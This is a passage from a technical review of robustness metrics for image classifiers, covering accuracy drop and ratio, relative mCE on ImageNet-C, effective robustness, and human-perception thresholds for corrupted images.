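Corrupted accuracy ranks A first and the constant classifier last. The drop and the ratio each swap these two positions, putting the constant classifier first even though it ignores the image.

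Ranking B above A is almost as hard to defend. If a share $p$ of the images in use are corrupted, A's overall accuracy in per cent is $95 - 25p$ and B's is $60 - 3p$. Judged by overall accuracy alone, A is better for every value of $p$, leading by 35 percentage points when no images are corrupted and by 13 when all of them are.

The loss in accuracy is still worth measuring. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, compare a model that falls from 80% to 75% on a harder test with one that falls from 90% to 76%. They want to call the first more robust, even though the second is more accurate on both tests. They are interested in whether a technique helps a model cope with changed images or just makes it a better classifier in general, and accuracy on corrupted images alone doesn't separate the two effects. The loss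 can also matter for planning. If a hospital hires enough people to catch a classifier's mistakes on clean images, with A it expects 5 errors per hundred and gets 30 when the images are corrupted, while with B it expects 40 and gets 43.

### Ratios and drops

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2020), in *Addressing Neural Network Robustness with Mixup and Targeted Labeling Adversarial Training*, use the ratio in the last column as a robustness score:

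$$R_c = \frac{A_c}{A}$$

They needed a common scale for 19 types of corruption and five adversarial attacks. They warn that a model with random outputs would score 1, and conclude that the score should be used only to compare models with similar clean accuracy. If two classifiers have the same clean accuracy, the one with the higher corrupted accuracy also has the smaller drop and the higher ratio, so under that restriction the choice of measure hardly matters.

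When clean accuracies differ, the drop and the ratio can also give conflicting results. A loss of 25 points leaves A with 74% of its correct answers but would leave B with only 58%. *CHAOS* (2025), a benchmark for models that read charts, combines the two kinds of loss in one score. If two models have the same absolute drop, the one with lower clean accuracy gets the lower score. The constant classifier has a perfect drop and a perfect ratio, so the score would need a further term for clean accuracy to penalize it.

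Correcting for chance doesn't help much either. With ten equally common classes, guessing is right 10% of the time, so one could subtract 10% from both accuracies before dividing. A would then score 60/85 = 0.71 and B 47/50 = 0.94, and the constant classifier would have no score, because its ratio would be zero over zero. But a classifier that is right 11% of the time on both clean and corrupted images would score a perfect 1. The problem affects every classifier that has little accuracy to lose, not only the constant one.

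The same objection applies to measures that do not use labels. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) studies models that turn an image into an embedding, a list of numbers that other programs can use. One of its measures is the largest angle between the embeddings of any two of several altered versions of an image. The smaller this angle, the more robust the model counts as being. A model that gave every image the same embedding would have an angle of zero, the best possible score.

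### Relative mCE and the step from AlexNet to ResNet

Hendrycks and Dietterich saw that a classifier could have a worse mCE than another and yet degrade more gracefully, so they added a second score to ImageNet-C. It has the same form as the corruption error but subtracts each network's clean error first:

$$\text{Relative } CE^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E^f_{s,c} - E^f_{\text{clean}}\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c} - E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\big)}$$

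The relative mCE is the average over the 15 corruption types. AlexNet again scores 100%, and a network scores more than 100% on a corruption type if it loses more accuracy than AlexNet. The formula in the paper has no inner brackets, so a reader could think it subtracts the clean error only once. The published results, however, fit subtracting it at every severity.

With JPEG compression, AlexNet's error rises from 43.5% on clean images to an average of 60.7%, an increase of 17.2 points. ResNet-50's error rises from 23.9% to about 46.7%, an increase of 22.8 points. ResNet-50's relative corruption error is therefore about 132%, although it makes fewer mistakes than AlexNet on the compressed images.

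Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, clean error fell from 43.5% to 23.9% and the mCE fell from 100% to 76.7%, but the relative mCE rose from 100% to 105.0%. VGG-11 and VGG-19, which came between them, had relative mCEs of about 123%. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that "corruption robustness in itself has barely changed", and went further in a chart caption, writing that the scores suggest a decline.

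Whether there was a decline depends on the measure. The published figures give approximate accuracies for both networks, averaged over all 75 corruptions.

| | AlexNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 56.5% | 76.1% |
| Corrupted accuracy | 21% | 39% |
| Absolute drop | 35 points | 37 points |
| Corrupted / clean | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Relative mCE | 100% | 105.0% |

ResNet-50 is slightly less robust than AlexNet by the drop and the relative mCE, but much more robust by the ratio. Under impulse noise, for example, AlexNet's accuracy falls from 56.5% to 7.7% and ResNet-50's from 76.1% to about 23%. ResNet-50 loses more points, but it keeps about 31% of its correct answers, while AlexNet keeps only 14%. The drop can never be larger than the clean accuracy, which favours weak classifiers under corruptions strong enough to remove most of their accuracy.

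ResNet-50 had fewer errors than AlexNet on clean images and on all 15 corruption types, so it was the better choice of the two in 2019. The relative mCE supports the narrower claim that ResNet-50's advantage under corruption was no larger than its advantage on clean images.

Dividing by AlexNet's losses also distorts the average more than dividing by its errors does. AlexNet loses 13.0 points of accuracy under brightness changes and 48.8 under impulse noise, so one point lost to brightness counts almost four times as much as one lost to impulse noise. In the ordinary mCE, the factor is about 1.6. A single corruption type can therefore dominate the average. SqueezeNet scores 229% on JPEG compression and at most 129% on any other type.

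The constant classifier best shows how the two scores differ. On ImageNet's 1,000 classes, it would be wrong 99.9% of the time. Its mCE would be about 129%, worse than that of any network in the paper, but its relative mCE would be zero.

The same paper reports an improvement after the apparent stagnation, with ResNeXt-101 reaching a relative mCE of 80.1%. DenseNet-161 and ResNeXt-50 had the same clean error of 22.9%, and DenseNet-161 did better on both scores, with an mCE of 66.4% against 68.2% and a relative mCE of 84.6% against 88.6%.

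### Effective robustness

Subtracting clean accuracy amounts to assuming that an ordinary classifier would lose nothing. Taori and colleagues instead estimate how much an ordinary classifier of the same clean accuracy does lose. They call the difference effective robustness:

$$\rho(f) = A_c(f) - \beta\big(A(f)\big)$$

Here $\beta$ is a baseline function that maps clean accuracy to the accuracy expected on the harder test. A classifier with $\rho = 0$ does as well as its clean accuracy predicts, and one with a positive $\rho$ does better. Taori and colleagues designed the measure mainly for tests made of newly collected photographs, but they also applied it to 38 image corruptions.

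They obtained the baseline by fitting a trend to 78 standard models, which had been through ordinary training on ImageNet with no special attempt at robustness. A straight line through raw percentages would not do, because it can leave the range from 0 to 100%. They therefore used the logit, the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. In the notation of Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, the baseline is

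$$\text{logit}\,\beta(x) = w\,\text{logit}(x) + b, \qquad \text{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

where the fit determines $w$ and $b$.

Suppose one ordinary model falls from 80% to 40% accuracy under a corruption and another falls from 90% to 60%. The first model's odds of being right go from 4 to 2/3 and the second's from 9 to 3/2, so the corruption divides both models' odds by six. This corresponds to $w = 1$ and $b = -\ln 6 \approx -1.79$. Classifier A has clean odds of 95 to 5, or 19. Dividing by six gives odds of 19/6, which is an accuracy of 76%. A reaches 70%, so its effective robustness is −6 points. B's predicted accuracy by the same calculation is 20%, but it reaches 57%, so its effective robustness is +37 points.

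For the constant classifier, the baseline predicts about 2% accuracy on corrupted images, which is below chance. The classifier's effective robustness is therefore +8 points, and it still ranks above A. Any baseline that predicts a loss at 10% clean accuracy will give the constant classifier a positive effective robustness. A baseline that levelled off at chance would reduce this to zero, which would still be higher than A's.

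Each of these figures depends on the reference models. If the two ordinary models had reached only 25% and 43% under the corruption, the corruption would have divided their odds by twelve. The prediction for A would then have been 61%, and its effective robustness +9 instead of −6, with no change to A. The figures also depend on the scale. A straight line through the original two models in raw percentages predicts 70% for A, making its effective robustness zero, and an impossible −100% for the constant classifier. The clean accuracies of B and the constant classifier are also far outside the reference models' range of 80 to 90%. Taori and colleagues acknowledge that the baseline can follow other trends elsewhere and may depend on more than clean accuracy, for example on the design of the network.

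A classifier can have high effective robustness and be worse than the one it replaces. Taori and colleagues therefore pair the measure with relative robustness, which is unrelated to relative mCE. It is the corrupted accuracy of a model $f'$ that has had some treatment for robustness, minus that of the model $f$ without the treatment:

$$A_c(f') - A_c(f)$$

If B were the result of treating A, its relative robustness would be 57 − 70 = −13 points, despite its effective robustness of +37. A useful treatment should make both values positive. In practice, models trained to resist adversarial attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on a test that takes the worst of several similar video frames, but the ResNet-50 models among them had an average relative robustness of −8.5 points. An untreated ResNet-50 would therefore have labelled more of those frames correctly.

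One can compare models at equal clean accuracy without a set of reference models. *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?* (2022), a study of language models, trains each model on samples of different sizes and interpolates between the results to get a curve of accuracy on the harder test against ordinary accuracy. In the example, this would mean training A's design on less data until it reached only 60% on clean images. If it then scored 20% on corrupted images, B would have a real advantage at that level of accuracy, and if it scored 58%, B would have none. A's fall from 95% to 70% isn't enough to tell which is true.

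### When accuracies fall on a line

Effective robustness makes most sense if ordinary models lie close to a single trend. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Accuracy on the Line* with thousands of models, from nearest-neighbour methods to modern neural networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on a harder test against its accuracy on the ordinary one, using the probit scale, which is close to the logit. They measured the fit with $R^2$, which is 1 if all models lie exactly on a line and 0 if a line explains none of the variation.

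On CIFAR-10-C, how well clean accuracy predicted accuracy on corrupted images depended on the corruption. Clean accuracy predicted accuracy in fog almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of 0.990 across 790 models. The $R^2$ was 0.940 for brightness changes, but only 0.44 for Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction. Changing a network's size, training it for longer or giving it more data of the same kind improved its accuracy in fog, but only by as much as its improvement on clean images predicted.

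Miller and colleagues offer a partial explanation from a simplified problem with two classes. Each class is a round cloud of points with a bell-shaped density, and the classifier separates them with a flat boundary. The shift multiplies the distance between the centres of the clouds by $\alpha$ and their spread by $\gamma$, and also moves the centres in a random direction that has nothing to do with the classifier. They prove that with high probability

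$$\Phi^{-1}(A_c) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(A)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the probit, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions, and images have a great many. With a slope of 0.7, a clean accuracy of 95% leads to 87.5% after the shift, and 60% leads to 57%. That is exactly the fall that B shows, so if the same line held for the ten-class example, B's effective robustness would be zero.

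In this model, the linear trend no longer holds if the shift changes the shape of the clouds as well as their size. Real images form elongated clouds because their pixels vary together, and noise equally strong in every direction makes these clouds rounder. When Miller and colleagues added noise with the same pattern of variation as the CIFAR-10 images, the $R^2$ rose from 0.44 to 0.93. They regard this as a possible explanation for some of the exceptions, not a full theory. They also found that every corruption gave a straighter trend on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10-C, and left the reason as an open question.

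Effective robustness is hard to interpret under Gaussian noise, where $R^2$ is 0.44. A positive value is meant to show that a model has something ordinary models lack, but many ordinary models lie well above or below the trend. Adjusting for clean accuracy is also less necessary under Gaussian noise, because clean accuracy explains less than half of the variation. In fog the adjustment is precise, and ordinary models differ very little after it.

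### Models trained on different data

The baseline also relies on the assumption that one clean test set fairly measures ordinary accuracy for every model. Shi and colleagues showed that this assumption can fail by comparing models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. They used a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set as the harder test. The YFCC models appeared more robust when ImageNet was the clean test, but the ImageNet models mostly appeared more robust when the clean test was drawn from YFCC.

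A model tends to score lower on a clean test that doesn't match its training data. The baseline then predicts a lower score on the harder test as well, and the model exceeds the prediction more easily. Shi and colleagues' remedy is to predict from two clean accuracies, $x$ and $y$, one for each source of training data:

$$\text{logit}\,\beta(x, y) = w_x\,\text{logit}(x) + w_y\,\text{logit}(y) + b$$

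With accuracy on two clean tests as predictors, the fitted line becomes a plane. For models trained on ImageNet, on the web collection LAION or on a mixture of both, this raised the $R^2$ on a test of drawings and other renditions from 0.216 to 0.982. Over four harder tests, average effective robustness fell from 5.96 points to zero for the LAION models and from 2.59 to 0.77 for the YFCC models. Much of CLIP models' reputation for exceptional effective robustness may therefore have come from the choice of clean test.

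None of these tests used artificial corruptions, so the size of the effect on ImageNet-C is unknown. But comparing ImageNet models with models trained on web data on ImageNet-C involves the same choice of clean test. Not everyone can apply the remedy, because it requires knowing what each model was trained on, which rules out models with private training data, and fitting the plane requires many additional models. Shi and colleagues add that it is unclear whether the harder tests are still unfamiliar to models trained on very large collections.

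Later work has strengthened that last doubt. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) trained CLIP on subsets of LAION that contained only natural images or only renditions. Its performance on the other kind fell to about the level of models trained on ImageNet. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) finds that standard tests are not hard enough for large models, possibly because the training data already included similar images. If so, a model can lie above the trend because it was trained on images like those in the harder test, and effective robustness no longer separates a property of the model from the effects of its training data.

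### One number, two numbers or a minimum

Someone who will use a classifier only on corrupted images needs only its corrupted accuracy, and adjusting that number for clean accuracy can only mislead them. Effective robustness is better than the drop or the ratio for testing whether a new training method does more than raise accuracy in general, provided that the reference models were trained on the same data and lie close to the trend. The drop and the ratio are safe as single scores only for comparing classifiers with nearly equal clean accuracy, and in that case they add little to corrupted accuracy.

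Reporting clean and corrupted accuracy together avoids most of the difficulty. Readers can calculate the drop and the ratio from the two figures, and effective robustness if they also have a baseline. A drop of 3 points reported alone could belong to a classifier with 60% accuracy or one with 98%. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a large comparison of image classifiers, normalises accuracy on unfamiliar test sets by clean accuracy but also gives the raw figures. The best vision-language model has a raw accuracy of 0.87, and the best self-supervised model 0.79.

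Reporting clean error and mCE as a pair does not always produce a ranking. In 2019, DenseNet-121 had a higher clean error than ResNet-50, 25.6% against 23.9%, but a lower mCE, 73.4% against 76.7%. Which model is better depends on how often images are corrupted, and the user has to choose between them. This is a drawback for a benchmark meant to pick a winner, but combining the two errors into a single score would only hide that choice.

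A standard or a contract needs a verdict of pass or fail. One option is a minimum clean accuracy $a$ together with a maximum drop $\tau$:

$$A \ge a \quad\text{and}\quad A - A_c \le \tau$$

With a minimum clean accuracy of 90% and a maximum drop of 10 points, A fails because its drop is too large, while B and the constant classifier fail because their clean accuracy is too low. The minimum must suit the data. If 90% of the scans in a medical dataset show healthy patients, a classifier that always answers "healthy" has 90% accuracy before and after any corruption, so it passes. In such cases, the minimum must be well above the share of the most common class, or the accuracy measure must weight each class equally.

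The rule can still reject the better of two classifiers. A classifier that falls from 90% to 80% passes, while one that falls from 99% to 85% fails, although it is more accurate on both clean and corrupted images. Both pass if we instead set a separate minimum for each accuracy, such as 90% on clean images and 80% on corrupted ones, and no classifier can then fail for being too accurate on clean images. A limit on the drop is worth adding only when someone relies on predictable performance, like the hospital with its fixed number of checkers.

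## Requiring constant performance only where people still recognise the object

A limit on the drop in accuracy is unfair if the corrupted images include some that nobody could recognise. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, deal with this by setting a requirement only for changes that do not affect people's performance. For those changes, they allow no drop in accuracy. Self-driving cars take over a task from human drivers, so Hu and colleagues expect the cars' vision to cope with at least the conditions that people cope with.

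Robustness requirements can be written so that a program can check them. For recognising cars in frosty pictures, one such requirement is that accuracy must not fall as long as the "visual change" is at most 0.84.

### Measuring visual change

A corruption's setting is a poor measure of its severity, because the same setting can affect two images differently. The same increase in brightness can reveal an object in a dark photograph and wash one out in a bright photograph. Hu and colleagues also reject the mean squared difference between pixels, which does not match what people perceive.

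They combine two measures of image quality, each of which compares an altered image $x'$ with the original $x$. The visual signal-to-noise ratio (VSNR) is infinite if people cannot see the change. Visual information fidelity (VIF) estimates how much of the original's visual information is left. It is 1 for perfect quality, falls towards 0 as the damage increases, and exceeds 1 if the alteration improves the image. Visual change is then

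$$\Delta_v(x,x') = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \text{VSNR}(x,x')=\infty \text{ or } \text{VIF}(x,x')>1\\ 1-\text{VIF}(x,x') & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

An image with a VIF of 0.16 has a visual change of 0.84, the limit for frost. Invisible changes and improvements both score 0.

The measure suits corruptions that weaken the image signal or add noise to it locally, including blur and changes in brightness or contrast. It does not suit geometric changes such as rotation, and it does not cover bad framing, the most common flaw in the photographs by blind people described earlier.

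### Keeping accuracy and keeping labels

Let $x'$ be a version of $x$ altered by one type of corruption at a randomly drawn setting. Correctness-preservation requires the accuracy on altered images within the tolerated range to be at least the clean accuracy $A$:

$$P\big[f(x') = y \;\big|\; \Delta_v(x,x') \le t_{\text{acc}}\big] \;\ge\; A$$

The threshold $t_{\text{acc}}$ is the largest visual change that leaves people's accuracy unaffected. Prediction-preservation has its own threshold, $t_{\text{pred}}$, and compares labels before and after the change:

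$$P\big[f(x') = f(x) \;\big|\; \Delta_v \le t_{\text{pred}}\big] \;\ge\; P\big[f(x') = f(x) \;\big|\; \Delta_v \le \varepsilon\big]$$

The right-hand side is the agreement under minimal change, where $\varepsilon$ is small enough to include only the most lightly altered images. Hu and colleagues use this as the target because 100% agreement may be unachievable. Engineers can check this requirement without correct labels, so they can use unlabelled pictures from a system in use.

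Hu and colleagues give an example with three photographs and six brightened versions of them. ResNet-50 correctly labels one of the three originals and two of the six brightened images. Its accuracy is one third on both sets, so it meets correctness-preservation. It keeps its original label on all three of the least altered images (100%) but on only five of all six (83%), so it fails prediction-preservation.

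Neither formula includes a minimum clean accuracy, so a classifier that gives every image the same label meets both.

### Choosing corruptions from a list of hazards

Hendrycks and Dietterich chose corruptions for ImageNet-C that they regarded as common. Hu and colleagues instead asked whether a corruption could lead to a hazard, and used an existing checklist to decide. The checklist came from *CV-HAZOP*, in which Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues adapted hazard and operability analysis, a standard method in industrial safety, to computer vision. They divided the path from scene to result into seven locations, such as the light sources, the medium that light travels through and the camera's electronics. They described these locations with 52 parameters and combined each parameter with 17 guide words, such as "no", "more" and "less". Over a year, experts worked out what each of the 884 combinations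 could mean and what harm it could do, producing 947 entries.

*CV-HAZOP Checklist*, in the copy that Hu and colleagues annotated, combines words such as "less" and "more" with properties of light sources. "Less" combined with the number of light sources means there are fewer lights than expected, so parts of the scene may be too dark for the sensor. "More" combined with the intensity of a light source leads to overexposed objects.

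Hu and colleagues removed checklist entries that a single altered image cannot represent, such as changes over time and faults in the algorithm. They compared the rest with 50 image transformations from ImageNet-C and a software library called Albumentations. Of the 50, 45 corresponded to a hazard, and 31 of those could vary continuously in strength. Keeping only one transformation per checklist entry left eight: contrast, defocus blur, brightness, frost, colour jitter, JPEG compression, Gaussian noise, and shifts in red, green and blue values.

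The checklist gives a documented reason for including each corruption but no frequencies. Eight transformations also represent very few of the 954 entries that Hu and colleagues counted as relevant. A classifier could meet all the requirements and still fail because of a hazard that none of them covers, such as one object hiding another.

### Finding the range that people tolerate

About 2,000 people took part in the experiment through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and then chose between "car" and "not a car". A noise pattern between pictures limited further processing in the brain. For each of the eight corruptions, Hu and colleagues prepared 1,000 pairs of original and altered ImageNet photographs, and five people judged each image. This gave 40,000 answers on altered images and 40,000 on originals. No participant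 saw two versions of the same photograph. Because people judged the originals under the same time limit, the baseline measures what they recognise at a glance rather than the label someone chose with unlimited time.

Hu and colleagues then sorted the image pairs into intervals of visual change and smoothed the results. In each interval they used a one-sided binomial test to compare people's accuracy with their accuracy on the originals. The threshold is meant to be where accuracy drops significantly at the 5% level, although the inequality in the printed rule is the reverse of the one in a usual significance test. They found the threshold for labels in the same way, using agreement on the least altered 5% of images as the baseline. They repeated the experiment with four of the corruptions on CIFAR-10, whose images are much smaller.

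| Corruption | ImageNet, accuracy | ImageNet, labels | CIFAR-10, accuracy | CIFAR-10, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 | | |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | | |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Red, green and blue shift | 0.82 | 0.67 | | |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
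| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 | | |

These values come from the paper's table. The table gives 0.87 for both brightness values on ImageNet, but the text gives 0.80 and 0.86, so it is unclear whether a brightened image with a visual change of 0.85 counts towards the accuracy requirement.

Most of the thresholds are high. For example, people could still recognise cars when blur had removed nearly all the information that VIF measures. Compared with these ranges, ImageNet-C goes too far for brightness and not far enough for Gaussian noise, defocus blur and frost, so it leaves out some heavily damaged pictures that people can still recognise.

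Each threshold is specific to one dataset and one task. For JPEG compression, the limit falls from 0.94 on ImageNet to 0.60 on CIFAR-10, where the originals already look blurry. Telling cars from everything else is also easier than telling dog breeds apart, for which people would probably need more detail. An abstract from the software engineering conference ESEC/FSE (2023) describes the framework as limited to simple tasks such as classification, while many safety-critical systems also have to locate and outline objects.

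Hu and colleagues tested whether the thresholds carry over to other images from the same dataset. They took two random subsets, each with 60% of the images, and found that the fitted curves did not differ significantly from each other or from the curve for all the data. This is weak evidence, because two such subsets share on average 60% of their images, and both are part of the full set.

The thresholds also depend on how many people took part. If people classify 95% of the original images correctly, their accuracy has to drop by about 2.3 percentage points before the test detects it with 250 answers per interval, and by about 5.1 points with 50. A smaller experiment would therefore tend to give a wider tolerated range and a stricter requirement for the classifier.

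This makes the method more lenient towards people than towards classifiers. People's accuracy can fall by a point or two within the tolerated range as long as the fall is not significant, but the method requires evidence that a classifier's accuracy has not fallen at all, so a classifier that gave the same answers as a typical participant could fail.

### Checking ResNet-50 under Gaussian noise

To check a classifier, Hu and colleagues estimate the gap between the required accuracy and the accuracy it reaches within the tolerated range. A gap of zero or less meets the requirement. For ResNet-50 under Gaussian noise, they tested 200 batches of 50 images. Accuracy was 99.53% on the originals and 99.08% on the noisy images, a gap of 0.0045 with a standard deviation of 0.0061. The upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is

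$$0.0045 + 1.645 \times 0.0061 \approx 0.0145$$

This upper limit is above zero, so the test has not shown that ResNet-50 meets the requirement. Hu and colleagues make the stronger claim that it "does not satisfy" it. The lower limit is about −0.0055, so with this standard deviation the true gap could also be zero or slightly negative. For labels, the gap is 0.0011 and the upper limit is about 0.0085, so the test has not shown that ResNet-50 meets the requirement there either.

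A better estimate of the uncertainty might support the stronger claim. The paper describes the standard deviation as measuring the spread between batches, which does not shrink as the number of batches grows. If the 10,000 image pairs were independent, the gap would have a standard deviation of only about 0.0012. The lower limit would then be about 0.0026, and ResNet-50 would have violated the requirement.

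None of the 13 models that Hu and colleagues tested met either requirement with 95% confidence for any corruption. This did not surprise them, since nobody had trained the models on the full tolerated range. The strictness of the test also contributes, because even with a correct standard deviation, a classifier with a true gap of exactly zero would pass only about one time in twenty. With the published figures, ResNet-50 would pass under Gaussian noise if the requirement allowed a drop of two percentage points, but not if it allowed one.

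The gaps for the ImageNet models, about half a percentage point or less, may understate the effect of noise. About ten of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are cars. If the check drew equally on all classes, a program that always answered "not a car" would be right about 99% of the time, almost as often as ResNet-50 under noise. In the extreme case, a drop of 0.45 points could then mean that noise made the classifier miss 45% of the cars. As with the mostly healthy medical scans, giving cars and non-cars equal weight would avoid this problem.

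Averaging over the tolerated range can also hide where the errors occur. If the most heavily corrupted tenth of the images accounted for the whole 0.45-point drop, accuracy on those images would be 4.5 points lower. Under the strict requirement, a classifier can make up for such a loss only by exceeding its clean accuracy on other altered images, which limits how much the average can hide. But with a two-point tolerance, accuracy on that tenth could fall by 20 points. Hu and colleagues find the human threshold interval by interval, and they could check the classifier the same way.

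They also argue that their method finds weaknesses that accuracy on ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C misses. Their two examples for prediction-preservation are not convincing. One is a ResNeXt network that ranks first for accuracy under Gaussian noise but fifth of six for keeping its labels. Its gap for labels is 0.0010 and the best network's is −0.0002, a difference much smaller than the standard deviation of 0.0045 they report for ResNet-50.

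The other example is RLATAugMixNoJSD, a CIFAR-10 network that ranks second for accuracy under JPEG compression but last for keeping its labels. Its figures may have been swapped in the table with those of another network, RLAT. In the table, RLAT loses 4.8 points of accuracy although only 2.3% of its labels change, which is impossible on the same images because every right answer lost is a changed label. RLAT also ranks first in the table for keeping its labels, but according to the text it comes last under JPEG compression.

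### Whether 200 milliseconds is long enough

Hu and colleagues kept the viewing time short to make the comparison with machines fair, but a driver who is unsure about a shape in the fog can look again. *SATBench* (2022) found that people recognised noisy or blurred objects more accurately when they had more time. If extra time helps most with badly damaged images, the thresholds are too low, and the requirement leaves out corruptions that people could see through with a longer look.

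The effect of viewing time may be modest. In *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (2014), people who saw a picture for 100 milliseconds reached about 92% of the accuracy of people who saw it for two seconds. That figure comes from one recognition task and does not measure how much extra time helps under heavy blur. Repeating part of the experiment with longer viewing times would show how much the thresholds change.

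### Human performance as a minimum or a ceiling

Hu and colleagues use human performance only to set the range of corruption over which a classifier's accuracy must stay constant. A classifier that stays at 70% throughout the range therefore passes even if people reach 95%, while one that falls from 99% to 98% fails.

"If a human can see it, so should your system" also states a stronger requirement than the paper's formulas do. The title applies to each image, but correctness-preservation compares averages, so a classifier can miss a visible car in one image and still meet the requirement by classifying another correctly.

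Another objection to using people to decide which corruptions are valid is that a label can remain correct even when people can't recognise the object. A pedestrian in thick fog is still a pedestrian, even if no driver can see them. People's performance measures whether they can still extract enough information to find the pedestrian, and a machine might be able to extract more.

There is evidence that vision models sometimes recognise distorted pictures better than people do. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) showed 19 students distorted pictures for 2.5 seconds each and asked them to choose among 16 categories. They compared the students with 58 vision models, and also tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a subset of the pictures. The best model clearly beat the best student when stickers or geometric shapes covered parts of the picture, and when a checkerboard pattern altered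 its brightness. On the other three distortions, the best model and the best student performed about equally well, though people beat every model on the strongest version of the distortion that breaks the picture into bent vertical lines.

The students had more than ten times as long to look as Hu and colleagues' participants, so very brief viewing does not explain why the models did better. But Li and colleagues deliberately chose artificial distortions that rarely occur even in large web collections, so their results provide little evidence about fog or camera noise. They also found that people and models often failed on different pictures. A model that is more accurate than people can therefore still miss objects that people see, which is a reason to keep a human standard even for very accurate models.

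*Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared 7,718 people with 21 models on 14 corruptions, using 16 categories and showing each picture for 200 milliseconds. No model matched human accuracy over the whole range of visual change, and the gap was largest for blur. Under Gaussian noise, three models overtook people once the visual change exceeded 0.85. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) suggests that training can reduce models' disadvantage under blur. A standard model's accuracy fell sharply as blur increased, while a model whose training imitated the development of human vision stayed much closer to the human results.

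These comparisons do not include the strongest models of 2026. *DistortBench* (2026) tests somewhat newer models, including GPT-5.4, but asks them to name the distortion instead of the object. The human participants' majority answer was correct 65.7% of the time, and the best of the 18 models was correct 61.9% of the time. *DistortBench* treats this difference as indicative because the human sample was small.

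Human performance thus works better as a minimum than as a ceiling, but Hu and colleagues' requirement covers too little to be a good minimum. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) analysed human accuracy under 65 combinations of distortion and strength. People did better than chance in 54 of them, but in only seven was their accuracy not significantly different from their accuracy on undistorted images. A rule that applies only where people are unaffected would cover those seven and leave out the other 47, in which people do worse than usual but still recognise some of the objects.

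Shen and colleagues cover the rest with two indices. The first measures how much of people's performance a model matches, and the second measures how much of the model's performance exceeds people's. Suppose people correctly label 90% of mildly corrupted images and 40% of heavily corrupted ones, while a model labels 80% and 60%, and both levels count equally. People average 65%, and the model falls short of them by an average of 5 percentage points, so the first index is 1 − 5/65 ≈ 0.92. The model averages 70% and exceeds people by an average of 10 points, so the second is 10/70 ≈ 0.14. The model's better results under heavy corruption do not cancel its shortfall under mild corruption.

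Requiring the first index to equal 1 would mean that the model must do at least as well as people at every level of corruption. If people recognise 60% of pedestrians in a certain density of fog, a classifier that recognises 30% would fail, even though Hu and colleagues set no requirement for fog that dense.

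## Severity measured by visible change

Comparing a model with people at every level of corruption requires a scale of levels. ImageNet-C has five severity levels for each corruption type. Each level is a parameter setting that the benchmark's designers chose for that type, such as the width of a blur or the spread of the noise. The third setting for blur need not be as strong as the third setting for noise, and the same setting for brightness can affect a dark photograph and a bright one differently.

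### How strong the numbered levels are

Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) measured the strength of severity levels in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*. They applied 59 kinds of degradation to 5,000 photographs from COCO, a collection for testing object detection. The 59 kinds were 19 corruptions in the style of ImageNet-C, 24 degradations from research on image quality and 16 simulated failures of cameras and other hardware. For each kind and level, they compared the degraded images with the originals and averaged the results.

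They used three measures. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) depends on the mean squared error (MSE) between pixel values. If these values run from 0 to 1, then

$$\text{PSNR} = -10\log_{10}(\text{MSE})$$

in decibels, and a lower figure means more damage. At 20 decibels a typical pixel is off by 10% of the full range, and at 10 decibels by about 32%. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and structure in small regions, and equals 1 for identical images. Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) compares features that a neural network extracts from the two images. It equals 0 for identical images and rises with the damage.

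At level 3 of the ImageNet-C-style corruptions, JPEG compression has a PSNR of 26.7 decibels, Gaussian noise 15.8 and frost 9.7. The mean squared error for frost is therefore about 50 times that for JPEG compression at the same severity level.

Even corruptions with the same name can differ. Two of the collections include a "Gaussian blur" with five levels:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
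|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR, ImageNet-C style | 27.5 | 24.3 | 22.9 | 21.9 | 20.8 |
| PSNR, image-quality set | 50.0 | 35.6 | 27.4 | 24.2 | 21.3 |
| LPIPS, ImageNet-C style | 0.171 | 0.316 | 0.402 | 0.462 | 0.544 |
| LPIPS, image-quality set | 0.000 | 0.026 | 0.161 | 0.300 | 0.491 |

By both measures, level 3 of the image-quality blur is about as strong as level 1 of the ImageNet-C-style blur. Their 1 − SSIM values, however, are 0.081 and 0.003 respectively, a gap so large that the two sets of SSIM figures may come from different calculations.

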